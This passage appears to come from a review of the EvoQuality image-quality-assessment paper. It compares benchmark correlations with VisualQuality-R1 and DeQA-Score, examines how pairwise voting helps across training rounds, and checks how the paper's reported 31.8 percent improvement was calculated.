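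VisualQuality-R1 is the closest to a matched comparison because it uses a pairwise reward similar to EvoQuality's but bases it on human ratings. Wen and colleagues suggest that EvoQuality generalizes better because it overfits less to one dataset. That seems plausible, but it also means the result depends on how narrow the labeled data are. When the supervised models were trained on human ratings from three datasets, DeQA-Score reached 0.75 on the remaining five, compared with 0.73 for EvoQuality.

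Voting on pairs helped mainly in the second round. A variant that averaged the model's own ratings, without comparing pictures, reached an average of 0.74 across all eight collections after one round and stayed there after the second. EvoQuality, which votes on pairs, reached 0.75 after the first round and 0.77 after the second. The paper reports an overall improvement of 31.8 percent, but the rise in the average from 0.615 to 0.770 is 25 percent. The higher figure is probably the average of the percentage gains on each collection.

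The best result on unseen collections came from combining human ratings with self-evolving training. EvoQuality started from a version of VisualQuality-R1 trained on human ratings from three collections, and raised that model's correlation on the other five from 0.72 to 0.77. Correlations on the three training collections stayed the same or rose slightly.
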